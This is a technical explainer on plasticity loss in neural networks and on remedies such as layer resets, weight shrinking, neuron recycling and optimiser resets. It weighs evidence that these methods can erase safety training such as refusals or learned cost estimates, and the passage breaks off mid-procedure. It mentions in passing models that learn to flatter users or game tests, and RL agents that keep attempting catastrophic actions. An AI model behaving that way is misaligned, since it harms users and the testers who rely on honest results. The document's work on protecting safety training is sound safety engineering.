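# Plasticity resets and the risk of erasing safety training

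## Why restoring the ability to learn could undo safety training

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to keep learning from new data within a fixed training budget. It tends to decline as training goes on, which researchers call plasticity loss. Most methods for restoring it overwrite, shrink or pull back some of the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the network has learned restraint, such as refusing harmful requests or staying within safety limits, these methods may remove some of that too. Whether this happens in practice is mostly unknown. There appears to be no published study that applies these methods to a safety-trained language model and measures its safety before and after, so the concern is based on related research.

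### An agent that stops learning

The clearest demonstration of plasticity loss comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. Many agents store past experience in a replay buffer and keep training on it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had gathered 100 samples, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those samples alone, then resumed ordinary training. The agent still had not recovered after nearly a million new samples.

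Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step instead of the usual one. To test whether it had gathered bad data, they gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised copy, whose scores rose quickly towards the best achievable. The buffer therefore held enough to learn from, but the old network could not use it. They named this tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later experience the primacy bias.

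Overfitting may not be the right explanation. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) report a rival account in which the agent's estimates of future reward diverge early on. In their hardest, noisiest tasks, this kind of instability did more damage than gradual plasticity loss. A survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the field's focus has shifted from early overfitting towards measurable symptoms, such as dead neurons and growing weights. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) say the precise cause is unknown because none of the proposed symptoms tracks the problem in every setting. Treatments therefore act on symptoms or on the whole network.

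Plasticity itself is easier to pin down than its cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp give a network with weights $\theta$ a new dataset $D$, run the training procedure $U$ for $T$ steps, and ask what fraction of the initial error $L$ has gone:

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta \mid D) = \frac{L(\theta \mid D) - L(U(\theta, T) \mid D)}{L(\theta \mid D)}$$

If training lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.2, plasticity is 0.8. If the same number of steps later in the network's life lowers the error only from 1.0 to 0.7, plasticity has dropped to 0.3. Klein and colleagues instead compare the old network with a freshly initialised one. They define plasticity loss as how much higher the old network's error is after both have trained on the same task.

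A network that has lost plasticity may keep its old knowledge but fail to add to it, whereas a network that forgets loses old knowledge as it takes in new data. Restoring plasticity can cause forgetting, because resetting weights to make room for new learning also erases whatever those weights encoded. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests after such a reset has, in effect, forgotten its safety training.

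The treatments fall into four families. A reset replaces some or all of the weights with freshly initialised ones. Shrink-and-perturb multiplies all the weights by a factor below one and adds random noise. Neuron recycling, as in ReDo, periodically finds dormant neurons (those whose average activation is very small compared with the rest of their layer) and reinitialises only those. Anchoring methods pull the current model towards an earlier set of weights or an earlier policy.

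### What safety training changes

Write the weights of a safety-trained model as

$$\theta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the pretrained weights and $\Delta$ for the safety update, the difference between the weights after safety training and the weights before it. (Where a developer first trains the model to follow instructions, the subtraction should start from the end of that stage.) *AsFT* (2025), a method for protecting safety during fine-tuning, uses the same subtraction to define an "alignment direction" in the space of weights.

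Post-training usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight openly released base models with their instruction-following versions. The weights differed by 0.6% to 15.6% of the size of the base weights, and by less than 5% in six of the eight models. These figures cover all post-training, so the share due to safety training is probably smaller. The size of the change also depends on the training method. With the amount of data and the number of steps held equal, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.14% after reinforcement learning in two models, compared with 0.35% and 0.94% after supervised fine-tuning, though neither was safety training.

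There is less evidence about where the update sits. Wang found that post-training as a whole alters almost every tensor (a block of weights in the model's files). Safety training on its own seems to make more concentrated changes. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares a model before and after one safety-only method and finds the largest changes in the first matrices of the feed-forward layers, with the attention weights comparatively stable. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) proposes that safety training makes minimal changes to the feed-forward weights, and that these changes push unsafe inputs into directions that the weights map to zero, while ordinary inputs pass through more or less as before. Jain, Lubana and colleagues worked out this mechanism on small models with artificial data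 and checked it where they could on Llama chat models.

A change as small as the safety update can still do harm. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random noise of the same size as a real post-training update to a model, and its accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 60% to 5%, so the direction of a change matters at least as much as its size. Engineers also can't recognise the safety update by its general shape. In Altaf's controlled runs, fine-tuning on instructions produced an update of much the same shape as fine-tuning on Wikipedia or on code, and preference training produced the same shape even after random swapping had made half the preference labels wrong.

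Klein and colleagues describe game-playing agents that keep roughly 80% of the old weights when they blend in fresh ones. Multiplying weights by 0.8 changes them by 20% of their size, even before any noise is added. That is a larger change than all of post-training made to any of Wang's eight models. Size is a crude guide here, since shrinking every weight equally preserves their proportions, but the change is still large compared with the changes made by the safety training it could erase.

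### Which kinds of restraint anyone has measured

"Safety training" covers several different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The simplest safety habit is refusal, where the model declines a harmful request. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, computed it by sending 80 harmful prompts to each model and searching the replies for refusal phrases. This method is quick but can mislead. One pretrained model with no safety training scored as partly safe because it repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the search counted this as a refusal.

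In constrained reinforcement learning, restraint takes the form of a learned cost estimate. The agent earns rewards for its task and incurs costs for unsafe events, such as entering a hazardous area. Alongside the network that predicts future reward it has another, the cost critic or safety critic, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as an estimate of the costs still to come from a given state if the agent keeps to its current policy. The quantity it predicts is the average value of

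$$c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots$$

where $c_t$ is the cost $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$, a number below one, discounts costs that lie further off. Training then steers the agent away from actions with a high predicted cost. This sort of restraint is unusually easy to study, because an engineer knows which network holds the estimate and can add up the costs the agent actually incurs.

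Honesty is harder to measure than refusal because it is a broader disposition that should show up across thousands of different situations. No single count captures it the way the attack success rate captures refusals.

Researchers have measured the damage from actual plasticity resets. They have also measured refusals after adding random noise to the weights, which isn't a method of restoring plasticity. Nobody seems to have measured honesty, or any similarly broad disposition, after either one. Readers who see a claim that a method "preserves alignment" should therefore ask whether the testers checked refusals or a broader disposition such as honesty.

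### The risk, and the case on the other side

Each of these methods needs a rule for which weights to change and by how much. The rules use age (a reset discards whatever past training left in the chosen layers, and an anchor weakens the effect of whatever came after a given date), size (shrinking takes most from the largest weights) or activity (recycling picks the least active neurons). None of these criteria measures whether a weight contributes to restraint, so the methods could erase safety training without targeting it.

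Blindness could still do systematic harm. Suppose an engineer anchors a model to its pretrained weights and pulls it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back. The result is

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\Delta$$

so the pull takes out exactly that fraction of the safety update. (An anchor that dates from after safety training has the opposite effect and helps to hold the update in place.) Or take the finding of Jain and colleagues that the changes from safety training act mainly on unsafe inputs. If some neurons fire only on such inputs, and the engineer measures activity on a dataset of code and mathematics, those neurons may look idle. This is an inference from the mechanism, and no experiment has confirmed it.

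Resets work well in reinforcement learning largely because the replay buffer survives them, so agents can relearn from stored experience. In experiments by Nikishin and colleagues, agents often regained their old scores within a few thousand steps, but did much worse when the team periodically emptied the buffer. A language model in continued training has no such store by default. After a reset, it will relearn what the new data covers, and if that data contains no examples of refusing harmful requests, the model has nothing from which to relearn refusal. Error on the new task could stay low throughout and so fail to reveal the loss.

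Identifying the weights responsible for a model's restraint and exempting them from a reset may not be enough to preserve its safety training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reviews several attempts to locate safety in particular weights. In two of them, freezing those weights during fine-tuning failed to keep the model safe.

A reset may also remove dispositions that nobody wanted, because it does not distinguish good early lessons from bad ones. Resets were originally meant to undo harmful early learning. Nikishin and colleagues show an agent whose value estimates diverged to implausible levels and stayed there through hundreds of thousands of further updates, while the version with resets learned a near-optimal policy. By analogy, a language model that had learned to flatter its users or game its tests might lose some of that habit along with its refusals.

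This probably shouldn't carry much weight without a test. The robot failed because its network was overtrained. Its stored experience was sound, so a fresh network trained on that experience did well. But a habit that the data or rewards themselves encourage would come back with retraining. The removal of an unwanted disposition would also be hard to confirm, because nobody may have identified it in the first place, whereas the developer put refusals in on purpose and can count them afterwards.

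### Three kinds of indirect evidence

Constrained reinforcement learning is the only one of the three in which researchers applied a plasticity-restoring intervention to a system with learned restraint. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) added periodic resets to an agent trained to keep its safety penalties under a limit in three simulated robot tasks. Final performance improved slightly, but penalties during training rose sharply. They explain that a reset agent loses all its knowledge of which states to avoid and keeps entering them until its safety critic has retrained. This is good evidence that a reset can erase restraint, but the numbers do not transfer to language models. The networks had only two hidden layers and no pretraining, and the environment kept penalizing them for every unsafe step. A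 chatbot in continued training would lack that steady correction.

Weight-noise tests have the opposite strengths, because they use the right models and measure the right behaviour but don't apply the right disturbance. Peng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Refusals held up within a region around the original weights, which the team named the safety basin, and collapsed almost at once beyond its edge, while general ability declined gradually. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes that one large change to the weights is more dangerous than many small ones, and several plasticity-restoring methods make such large changes. Unlike random noise, however, a reset wipes chosen layers completely and an anchor pulls along one particular line, and in real use more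 training follows. *AsFT* reports that a model tolerates much larger moves along the alignment direction than along harmful ones, so a basin mapped with random noise poorly predicts the effect of a directed change.

Unlearning research studies how to make a trained model stop producing something, often dangerous or private knowledge. In the version that Jain and colleagues analyse, training rewards the preferred reply and penalises the unwanted one. This research can help show whether a change to the weights has removed a learned behaviour or only hidden it, and how readily the behaviour returns with further training. Both matter to anyone trying to repair a model after a reset. As evidence about plasticity, the research is limited because it usually targets knowledge, and restraint may be easier or harder to remove. Engineers also design an unlearning method to remove something specific,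 so its success is weak evidence of how often a method without that aim would remove the same thing by accident.

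## Deciding whether the model needs an intervention

A plasticity reset can erase safety training, so an engineer should first check whether the model has lost plasticity. Slow progress alone doesn't establish this, because a badly set learning rate or an uninformative reward also slows training.

### Measuring plasticity on a copy

The most direct test is to give the model something new to learn and see how quickly it learns. The engineer copies the current weights, trains the copy on a held-out task (the probe) for a fixed number of steps, records how the error falls, and deletes the copy. Running the same probe on an earlier checkpoint gives a baseline. The original weights never change, so the test can't affect the model's refusals.

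Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, paused their reinforcement learning agents every 5,000 steps and trained copies of the network for 2,000 steps to match ten random functions of its stored observations. Networks from later checkpoints learned more slowly, but their error did not level off early at a high value. An engineer who sees the same pattern may be able to train the model for longer instead of intervening.

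The score should measure improvement as a proportion of the starting error, as Bordne and Biedenkapp's formula does. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a well-trained checkpoint has little error left to remove, so its absolute improvement will look poor. For example, a checkpoint that goes from 0.2 to 0.1 has removed half its error, while one that goes from 1.0 to 0.6 has removed only 40%, although its absolute improvement is four times as large.

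If the model has had safety training, it is worth measuring the copy's attack success rate before deleting it. This shows how much restraint ordinary training on new data already removes and gives engineers a baseline for judging any later intervention.

### What the cheaper signs miss

Probes use compute, so researchers have looked for signs of plasticity loss in the network itself. The usual candidates are dormant neurons, feature rank, weight norm and curvature. A low feature rank means the network's internal representations vary along only a few independent directions. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where it is high, a training step can easily overshoot.

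These signs track plasticity loss in only some experiments. When Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on a range of tasks, larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss in agents given photographs, but with slightly less in agents given handwritten digits. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that dormant neurons, feature rank, weight norm and shrinking updates each fail to explain plasticity loss in some settings. It proposes that networks lose plasticity because they run out of directions in which the training loss curves, whereas Lyle and colleagues emphasise how sharp the curvature becomes.

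The signs can contradict each other. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared eight training methods on an image task and found that the networks with the most dormant neurons ended with the smallest weights (a rank correlation of −0.95). Dormant neurons receive no gradient to offset weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. An engineer who checked only for growing weights would have judged those networks the healthiest.

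A network can also develop problems while its weight norm stays stable. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) found in *SingularClip* that layers come to amplify some directions far more than others, which weakens any learning signal along the less amplified directions. In their experiments, this imbalance kept growing even while weight decay limited the overall size of the weights.

Wang and colleagues proved that a network can have a high feature rank and still be unable to learn a new task. They constructed a small network whose features had almost full rank but were identical for the two inputs that the task required it to distinguish. The gradient was exactly zero, so training could not help. By contrast, a wide enough network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in one step.

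They then tested how often each sign picked the more trainable of two checkpoints, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for predicting one training step ahead:

| Sign | Slowly changing regression | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Curvature (rank) | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| Feature rank (effective) | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| Share of active neurons | 67.1% | 34.6% |

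Optimization readiness is their own measure. With $g$ for the average gradient on the new task, $L$ for the current loss and $V$ for how much the gradient varies from batch to batch, it equals

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{L} \times \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + V}$$

Optimization readiness has two factors, the strength of the learning signal and its reliability. Unlike feature rank and the share of active neurons, it takes the new task's correct answers into account. Curvature does too, but optimization readiness is tied more directly to learning. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, it gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from the next training step. Calculating it requires no training, and ten examples were enough in the regression task. But the largest network in these tests had three hidden layers of 100 neurons, so for a language model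 the measure, like the older signs, is best used to decide when to run a probe.

### Plasticity loss in language models

Until recently there was little evidence that language models trained on ordinary text lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight GPT-style models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables that store a vector for each token (a word or word fragment). They trained the models on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured the area under its error curve, which is smaller when the model learns faster.

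Early training helped the larger models. The largest model's area shrank by more than 1.5%, as knowledge of other languages carried over to Vietnamese. But the area eventually began to grow in every model, right after the first cycle in the two smallest and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model.

The researchers added probes within cycles to locate the turning points more precisely, and found that the language a model had just trained on affected the result. In the 27-million-parameter model, the area was about 2% larger after Japanese than after English, enough to hide the effect they were looking for. They therefore probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. Anyone probing a model should likewise compare checkpoints that have just trained on similar data.

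The turning points roughly follow a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks that a model reads before it starts to lose plasticity, and $P$ is its number of parameters. Doubling a model's parameters delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Larger models clearly start to lose plasticity later, but the evidence that $T$ grows more slowly than $P$ is weaker. The exponent is estimated from eight models with a standard error of 0.10, and it is less than two standard errors below one.

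The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and at about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens but saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion.

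Extrapolating to frontier models is much less reliable. For 70 billion parameters, over 200 times the largest model in the study, the formula gives about 60 trillion tokens. Moving the exponent by two standard errors in either direction, with the line pivoting at the middle of the data, changes that estimate to about 13 trillion or 280 trillion. Many frontier models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and it isn't clear whether the formula should count all of them or only those in use. The study gives good reason to expect that large models can lose plasticity, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular model has.

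The formula also gives the point at which the decline starts, which is when the model learns Vietnamese fastest. The 27-million-parameter model reached that point at about 80 billion tokens, but it only began to learn more slowly than it had after its first cycle at 320 billion.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the team trained them on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt language switches were not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model took longer to decline on the mixture, falling below its first probe result after 475 billion tokens.

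No single diagnostic explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell for twelve cycles after learning had begun to slow. In the 53-million-parameter model, weights grew while learning was still improving. More than 95% of the neurons in one layer of that model became dormant, yet the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse without any further rise in dormancy. The team also counted attention heads (the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use) that had become fixed on very few tokens or spread almost evenly over all of them, but these counts didn't consistently track the decline.

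### When the data change gradually

Most laboratory tests of plasticity switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. Under abrupt changes, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. Liu and Mou then blended each set of labels into the next. Blending in steps of 50% reduced the decline, and steps of 2% kept accuracy almost perfect, though blending still showed minor losses in their main comparison.

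They saw the same pattern when they trained a one-layer language model on a series of ciphers and gradually raised the share of examples from the next cipher. Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best solution only slightly, so training can follow it, while a sudden change may leave the network in a poor region that it can't easily escape.

These findings are compatible with those of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. Abrupt change makes plasticity loss worse, but a long enough training run can cause the loss without any change. Liu and Mou used small networks and artificial tasks, so it is unknown how much gradual change would help a large language model.

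Phasing in new data is still an easy precaution, as long as the engineer doesn't phase out the safety data. Liu and Mou's sampling scheme reduces the share of old examples to zero. Any refusal examples among them would disappear too, so it would be wise to hold the share of refusal examples constant.

### Remedies that leave the trained weights in place

Some remedies change how the model trains without overwriting anything it has learned. Applying one leaves the model's refusals unchanged, so any harm to safety comes from the training that follows.

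The mildest intervention is to reset the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. Lyle and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the task changes suddenly. The first average adapts faster than the second, so Adam divides a large number by a small one and the steps become huge. In one small network, these steps disabled most of the neurons.

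*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) reset both averages to zero at regular intervals, which often improved an agent's scores across 12 Atari games. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) found that resetting only Adam's step counter was enough to improve performance, so stale averages may not have been the problem.

Either kind of reset can cause an abrupt first step. Adam uses the counter to correct for averages that started at zero. After a full reset, the corrected averages on the first step are simply $g$ and $g^2$, where $g$ is now the gradient for a single weight, and the step is

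$$\alpha \, \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = \pm\alpha$$

Almost every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate $\alpha$, however small its gradient. This includes weights that matter little for the new data, some of which may support refusals. Resetting only the step counter cuts the first step to about a third of its normal size at Adam's default settings. At the settings Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used for their language models, the same reset would roughly double the first step. A short warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, limits the damage in both cases.

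Re-warming raises a learning rate that has decayed over training. It can help because, as Kastner and colleagues explain, normalisation layers make the effective learning rate proportional to $\alpha / \|\theta\|$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the weight norm. If the norm doubles, the effective learning rate halves unless the engineer raises $\alpha$. A higher rate also risks moving every weight further from its safety-trained value, so the engineer should choose the lowest rate at which the probe recovers.

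Resetting the optimiser and restarting the warm-up do not fully prevent plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did both for every new language, and their models still lost plasticity.

A third option is to raise weight decay during pretraining, which only helps a developer who hasn't trained the base model yet. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, for which the usual setting is 0.1. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a setting of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With 140 tokens per parameter, tested on only one model design, the best setting was 0.3, which raised the pretraining loss only slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621. A setting of 1.0 raised the loss to 2.706 and lowered accuracy on general benchmarks from 61% to 56%.

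Han and colleagues also fine-tuned these models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored their replies to 100 harmful prompts. They report that models pretrained with higher weight decay did better, so such models may learn more readily from safety training. They did not test whether the models keep that training after further training on something else. More plastic models sometimes retained less of their earlier ability, and they could lose safety training in the same way.

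Raising weight decay after safety training is riskier. At a pretraining-scale learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 1.0, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a third in 1,000 steps. If some weights matter only for harmful requests and the new data contain none, no gradient would counteract that shrinkage. At a typical fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 and the same weight decay, the weight would shrink by only 1% in 1,000 steps.

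### A decision procedure

Misdiagnosis is especially likely when a language model stops improving during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because several other faults look much like plasticity loss. A supervised probe, which trains the model on correct answers, helps distinguish plasticity loss from these faults because it involves neither rewards nor exploration.

1. Run the probe on copies of the current checkpoint and an earlier one, each with a fresh optimiser, at the present learning rate and at rates about three times lower and higher. If the current checkpoint lags only at the present rate, change the rate. If it lags at all of them, plasticity loss is the likely cause, and large gradients that barely move the weights, which *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports in over-trained fine-tuned models, would support that. Go to step 5. If it keeps up at the present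 rate, look at the reward and exploration.

2. Sample many answers to the problems on which the model is stuck, and check some of the scores by hand. If the scores are wrong, repair the reward. If every answer really is wrong, the model has no success to learn from. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that training in this situation can reinforce the model's most confident answer even when it is incorrect. Easier problems or worked solutions would help, and a reset would not.

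3. Compare how many problems the model solves in one attempt with how many it solves in 256. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the first figure rose while the second fell below the original model's level after about 300 steps. A gap like this suggests that the model has stopped exploring alternatives. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trace late collapses to training that concentrates on a single strategy, and gained up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines by keeping several in use.

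4. Check whether the run has simply gone on too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that accuracy on held-out problems levelled off after a few passes through the data, while success on the training problems kept climbing. In *RLoop* (2025), models went on learning new problems but forgot old ones about as fast. Those models could still learn, and a reset would probably have made the forgetting worse.

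5. If the probe does point to plasticity loss, estimate how many extra training steps would make up for it. A loss of a percent or two, like most of the changes in the Vietnamese probe, is unlikely to justify overwriting the weights of a safety-trained model. For a larger loss, try an optimiser reset with a warm-up and then a higher learning rate, each on a copy, and measure both the probe score and the attack success rate after further training. Consider changing the weights directly only if the copy still learns too slowly.

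## Resetting layers or whole networks

When milder methods fail, the most drastic option is to reset some layers or the whole network. Almost everything known about resets comes from reinforcement learning, where agents usually regain their performance quickly because they can relearn from stored experience. Whether they also relearn to avoid unsafe actions depends on what that experience still contains.

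### How a reset works

The procedure of Nikishin and colleagues requires only two decisions, how many layers to reset and how often:

1. Train the agent as usual and store its experience in the replay buffer.
2. At a fixed interval, replace the chosen layers with new random weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training. Do the same in any duplicate networks the algorithm keeps, such as the slow-moving copies that stabilise its value estimates.
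3. Clear the optimiser's running averages for those weights.
4. Keep the replay buffer and go straight back to acting and training.

The third step makes little difference, because Adam's two averages adjust to the new gradients within about 10 and 1,000 updates, respectively. The agents did almost equally well without this step.

How many layers to reset depends on which ones hold useful knowledge. Resetting the whole network noticeably lowered the scores of an agent that plays Atari games from raw pixels, since it had learned a lot about interpreting images. A robot controller that receives clean sensor readings has less to relearn, so a full reset worked well. Klein and colleagues report evidence that plasticity loss concentrates in the later layers, and Nikishin and colleagues suggest starting with the last one to three, at an interval that gives 3 to 10 resets per run.

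They tested three standard agents:

| Agent and task | Layers reset | Interval (steps) | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robots with sensor readings | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

A score of 1 on the Atari games matches human performance, and the maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000. Each score comes from the agent's best settings, so the scores don't show how much the benefit depends on the amount of training per step. When SAC made 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled its score, from 301 to 651. When it made only one, resets lowered the score from 500 to 401, though the error ranges overlap. Resets therefore helped most where heavy reuse of old data had damaged the network. Language models usually see most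 of their pretraining text only a few times, so they may have less to gain from resets.

A partial reset also disturbs the layers it leaves in place. The new random layers send arbitrary gradients back through the remaining layers, and Nikishin and colleagues saw gradients grow temporarily after resets. In a safety-trained model, these gradients could weaken the model's restraint by altering layers that the engineer meant to preserve. Freezing those layers until the new ones have stabilized would be a sensible precaution.

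Klein and colleagues describe a variant, plasticity injection, that avoids the abrupt change. It freezes the network's old final layers, $h_{\text{old}}$, and adds two identical sets of fresh ones. One set can learn, while the other stays frozen and its output counts negatively:

$$h_{\text{old}}(s) + h_{\text{new}}(s) - h_{\text{frozen}}(s)$$

The two new sets of weights cancel out at first, so the network behaves exactly as it did before. In a language model, this should leave refusals intact at the moment of the intervention. Later training could still override the refusals, because the new layers can learn to outweigh the old ones.

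### Restraint that the data no longer teach

After an ordinary reset, an agent rebuilds its behaviour from whatever data and rewards remain. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer acts as a model of the world. The agent loses its learned behaviour, but the buffer still holds a record of its past actions and their results. The agent can relearn restraint from that record only if the record includes the harm its actions caused.

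Suppose a buffer holds the latest million steps, and an agent spends 1% of its first million steps in hazardous states. This gives the agent's cost critic 10,000 penalised examples from which to learn what to avoid. The agent then avoids hazards completely for another million steps, which overwrite the first million and leave no hazardous examples in the buffer. The agent still avoids hazards because what it learned is stored in its weights.

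If the engineer resets the network at this point, a fresh cost critic trained on the buffer will learn to predict zero cost for every action. That prediction fits the stored data perfectly, so the training error is low even though the critic is wrong about hazardous states. The agent has to enter those states again before the critic can be corrected.

The reset agent may also learn more slowly than it did the first time. If it again spends 1% of its time in hazards, its first 1,000 steps will produce ten penalised examples. In the original run, those ten would have been among only 1,000 stored steps, so a random training batch of 256 would have included two or three of them. Now they are among a million stored steps, and only about one batch in 390 includes any of the ten.

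Agents can lose this restraint even without a reset. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that once catastrophic episodes drop out of the replay buffer, the agent's value estimates stop discouraging a return to them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action, and later the agent was only penalized for them. It learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped attempting them, and the rate fell only when the researchers turned learning off. The paper also reports that in an ordinary agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. A reset could cause a sudden loss of restraint that might otherwise be gradual or partial.

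Lipton and colleagues keep the dangerous examples in a separate store that is safe from overwriting. From it they train a second network, the fear model $F$, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is near. Half the examples in each of its training batches come from the danger store. They then subtract its estimate from the value the agent is learning to predict:

$$y = r + \max_{a} Q(s', a) - \lambda F(s')$$

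Here $r$ is the reward, $Q(s', a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in the next state $s'$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. They proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy visits danger states at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$.

In the example above, keeping all 10,000 penalised steps would take up 1% of the buffer. An engineer could then retrain the fear model on them after a reset, before letting the agent act. Similarly, an engineer could keep a language model's refusal examples, or distil from the old model if those examples are gone.

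### Resets in an agent trained to limit harm

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a reset does to restraint. They began with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an agent that maximises reward while keeping its cost in bad outcomes below a limit. Its safety critic estimates the average future cost of each action and how much that cost varies, then combines the two:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{mean cost} + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha} \times \text{standard deviation}$$

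This quantity is the conditional value at risk, the expected cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, assuming costs follow a normal distribution with density $\phi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the quantity equals the mean cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations.

They used three tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments with hazards. In PointGoal, a simple robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazards. In PointButton, it has to press a series of buttons in order. CarGoal repeats the first task with a wheeled robot that is harder to steer. Each run lasted 2 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 and a buffer that held a million steps. The team compared plain WCSAC, WCSAC with a reset every 400,000 updates, and an ensemble of two agents that they reset in turn. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

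Ordinary resets raised the single agent's return slightly, but its safety cost during training rose sharply. The ensemble achieved a higher return than the single agent with resets and kept the safety cost far lower. The single agent's buffer survived each reset, so keeping the data does not by itself prevent harm. A fresh agent starts acting before its safety critic has had time to learn from the stored data.

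Kim and colleagues plot return at test time but cost during training. Their results therefore show how much harm the agents did while relearning, but not whether the finished agents were as safe as the one that was never reset.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows why an engineer might want to erase some caution. In a grid world where stepping into water brought a penalty and ended the episode, the agent came to assign equally low values to nearly all states. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and rarely reached the goal. The paper attributes this to severe penalties early in training. A reset might let such an agent explore again, but it would also remove the justified part of its caution.

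Mani and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict how many steps away the nearest harm is, and gave its output to the agent as an extra input. They found that this network remained useful when they froze it and moved it to a new task. This suggests that knowledge of hazards can stay useful without the policy that was used to gather it, so an engineer might be able to reset the policy and keep the network. Keeping an ordinary cost critic is less straightforward, because its estimates are based on how the agent behaved before the reset.

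### Keeping an older network in charge

The ensemble of Kim and colleagues protects against a newly reset agent by having the older one judge its actions. Both agents train on the same replay buffer, and their resets are 200,000 updates apart, so the older agent always has at least that much training behind it. At each step:

1. Both agents propose an action.
2. The agent whose last reset was longer ago estimates the value $Q_k$ and the cost $C_k$ of each proposal, using its own critics.
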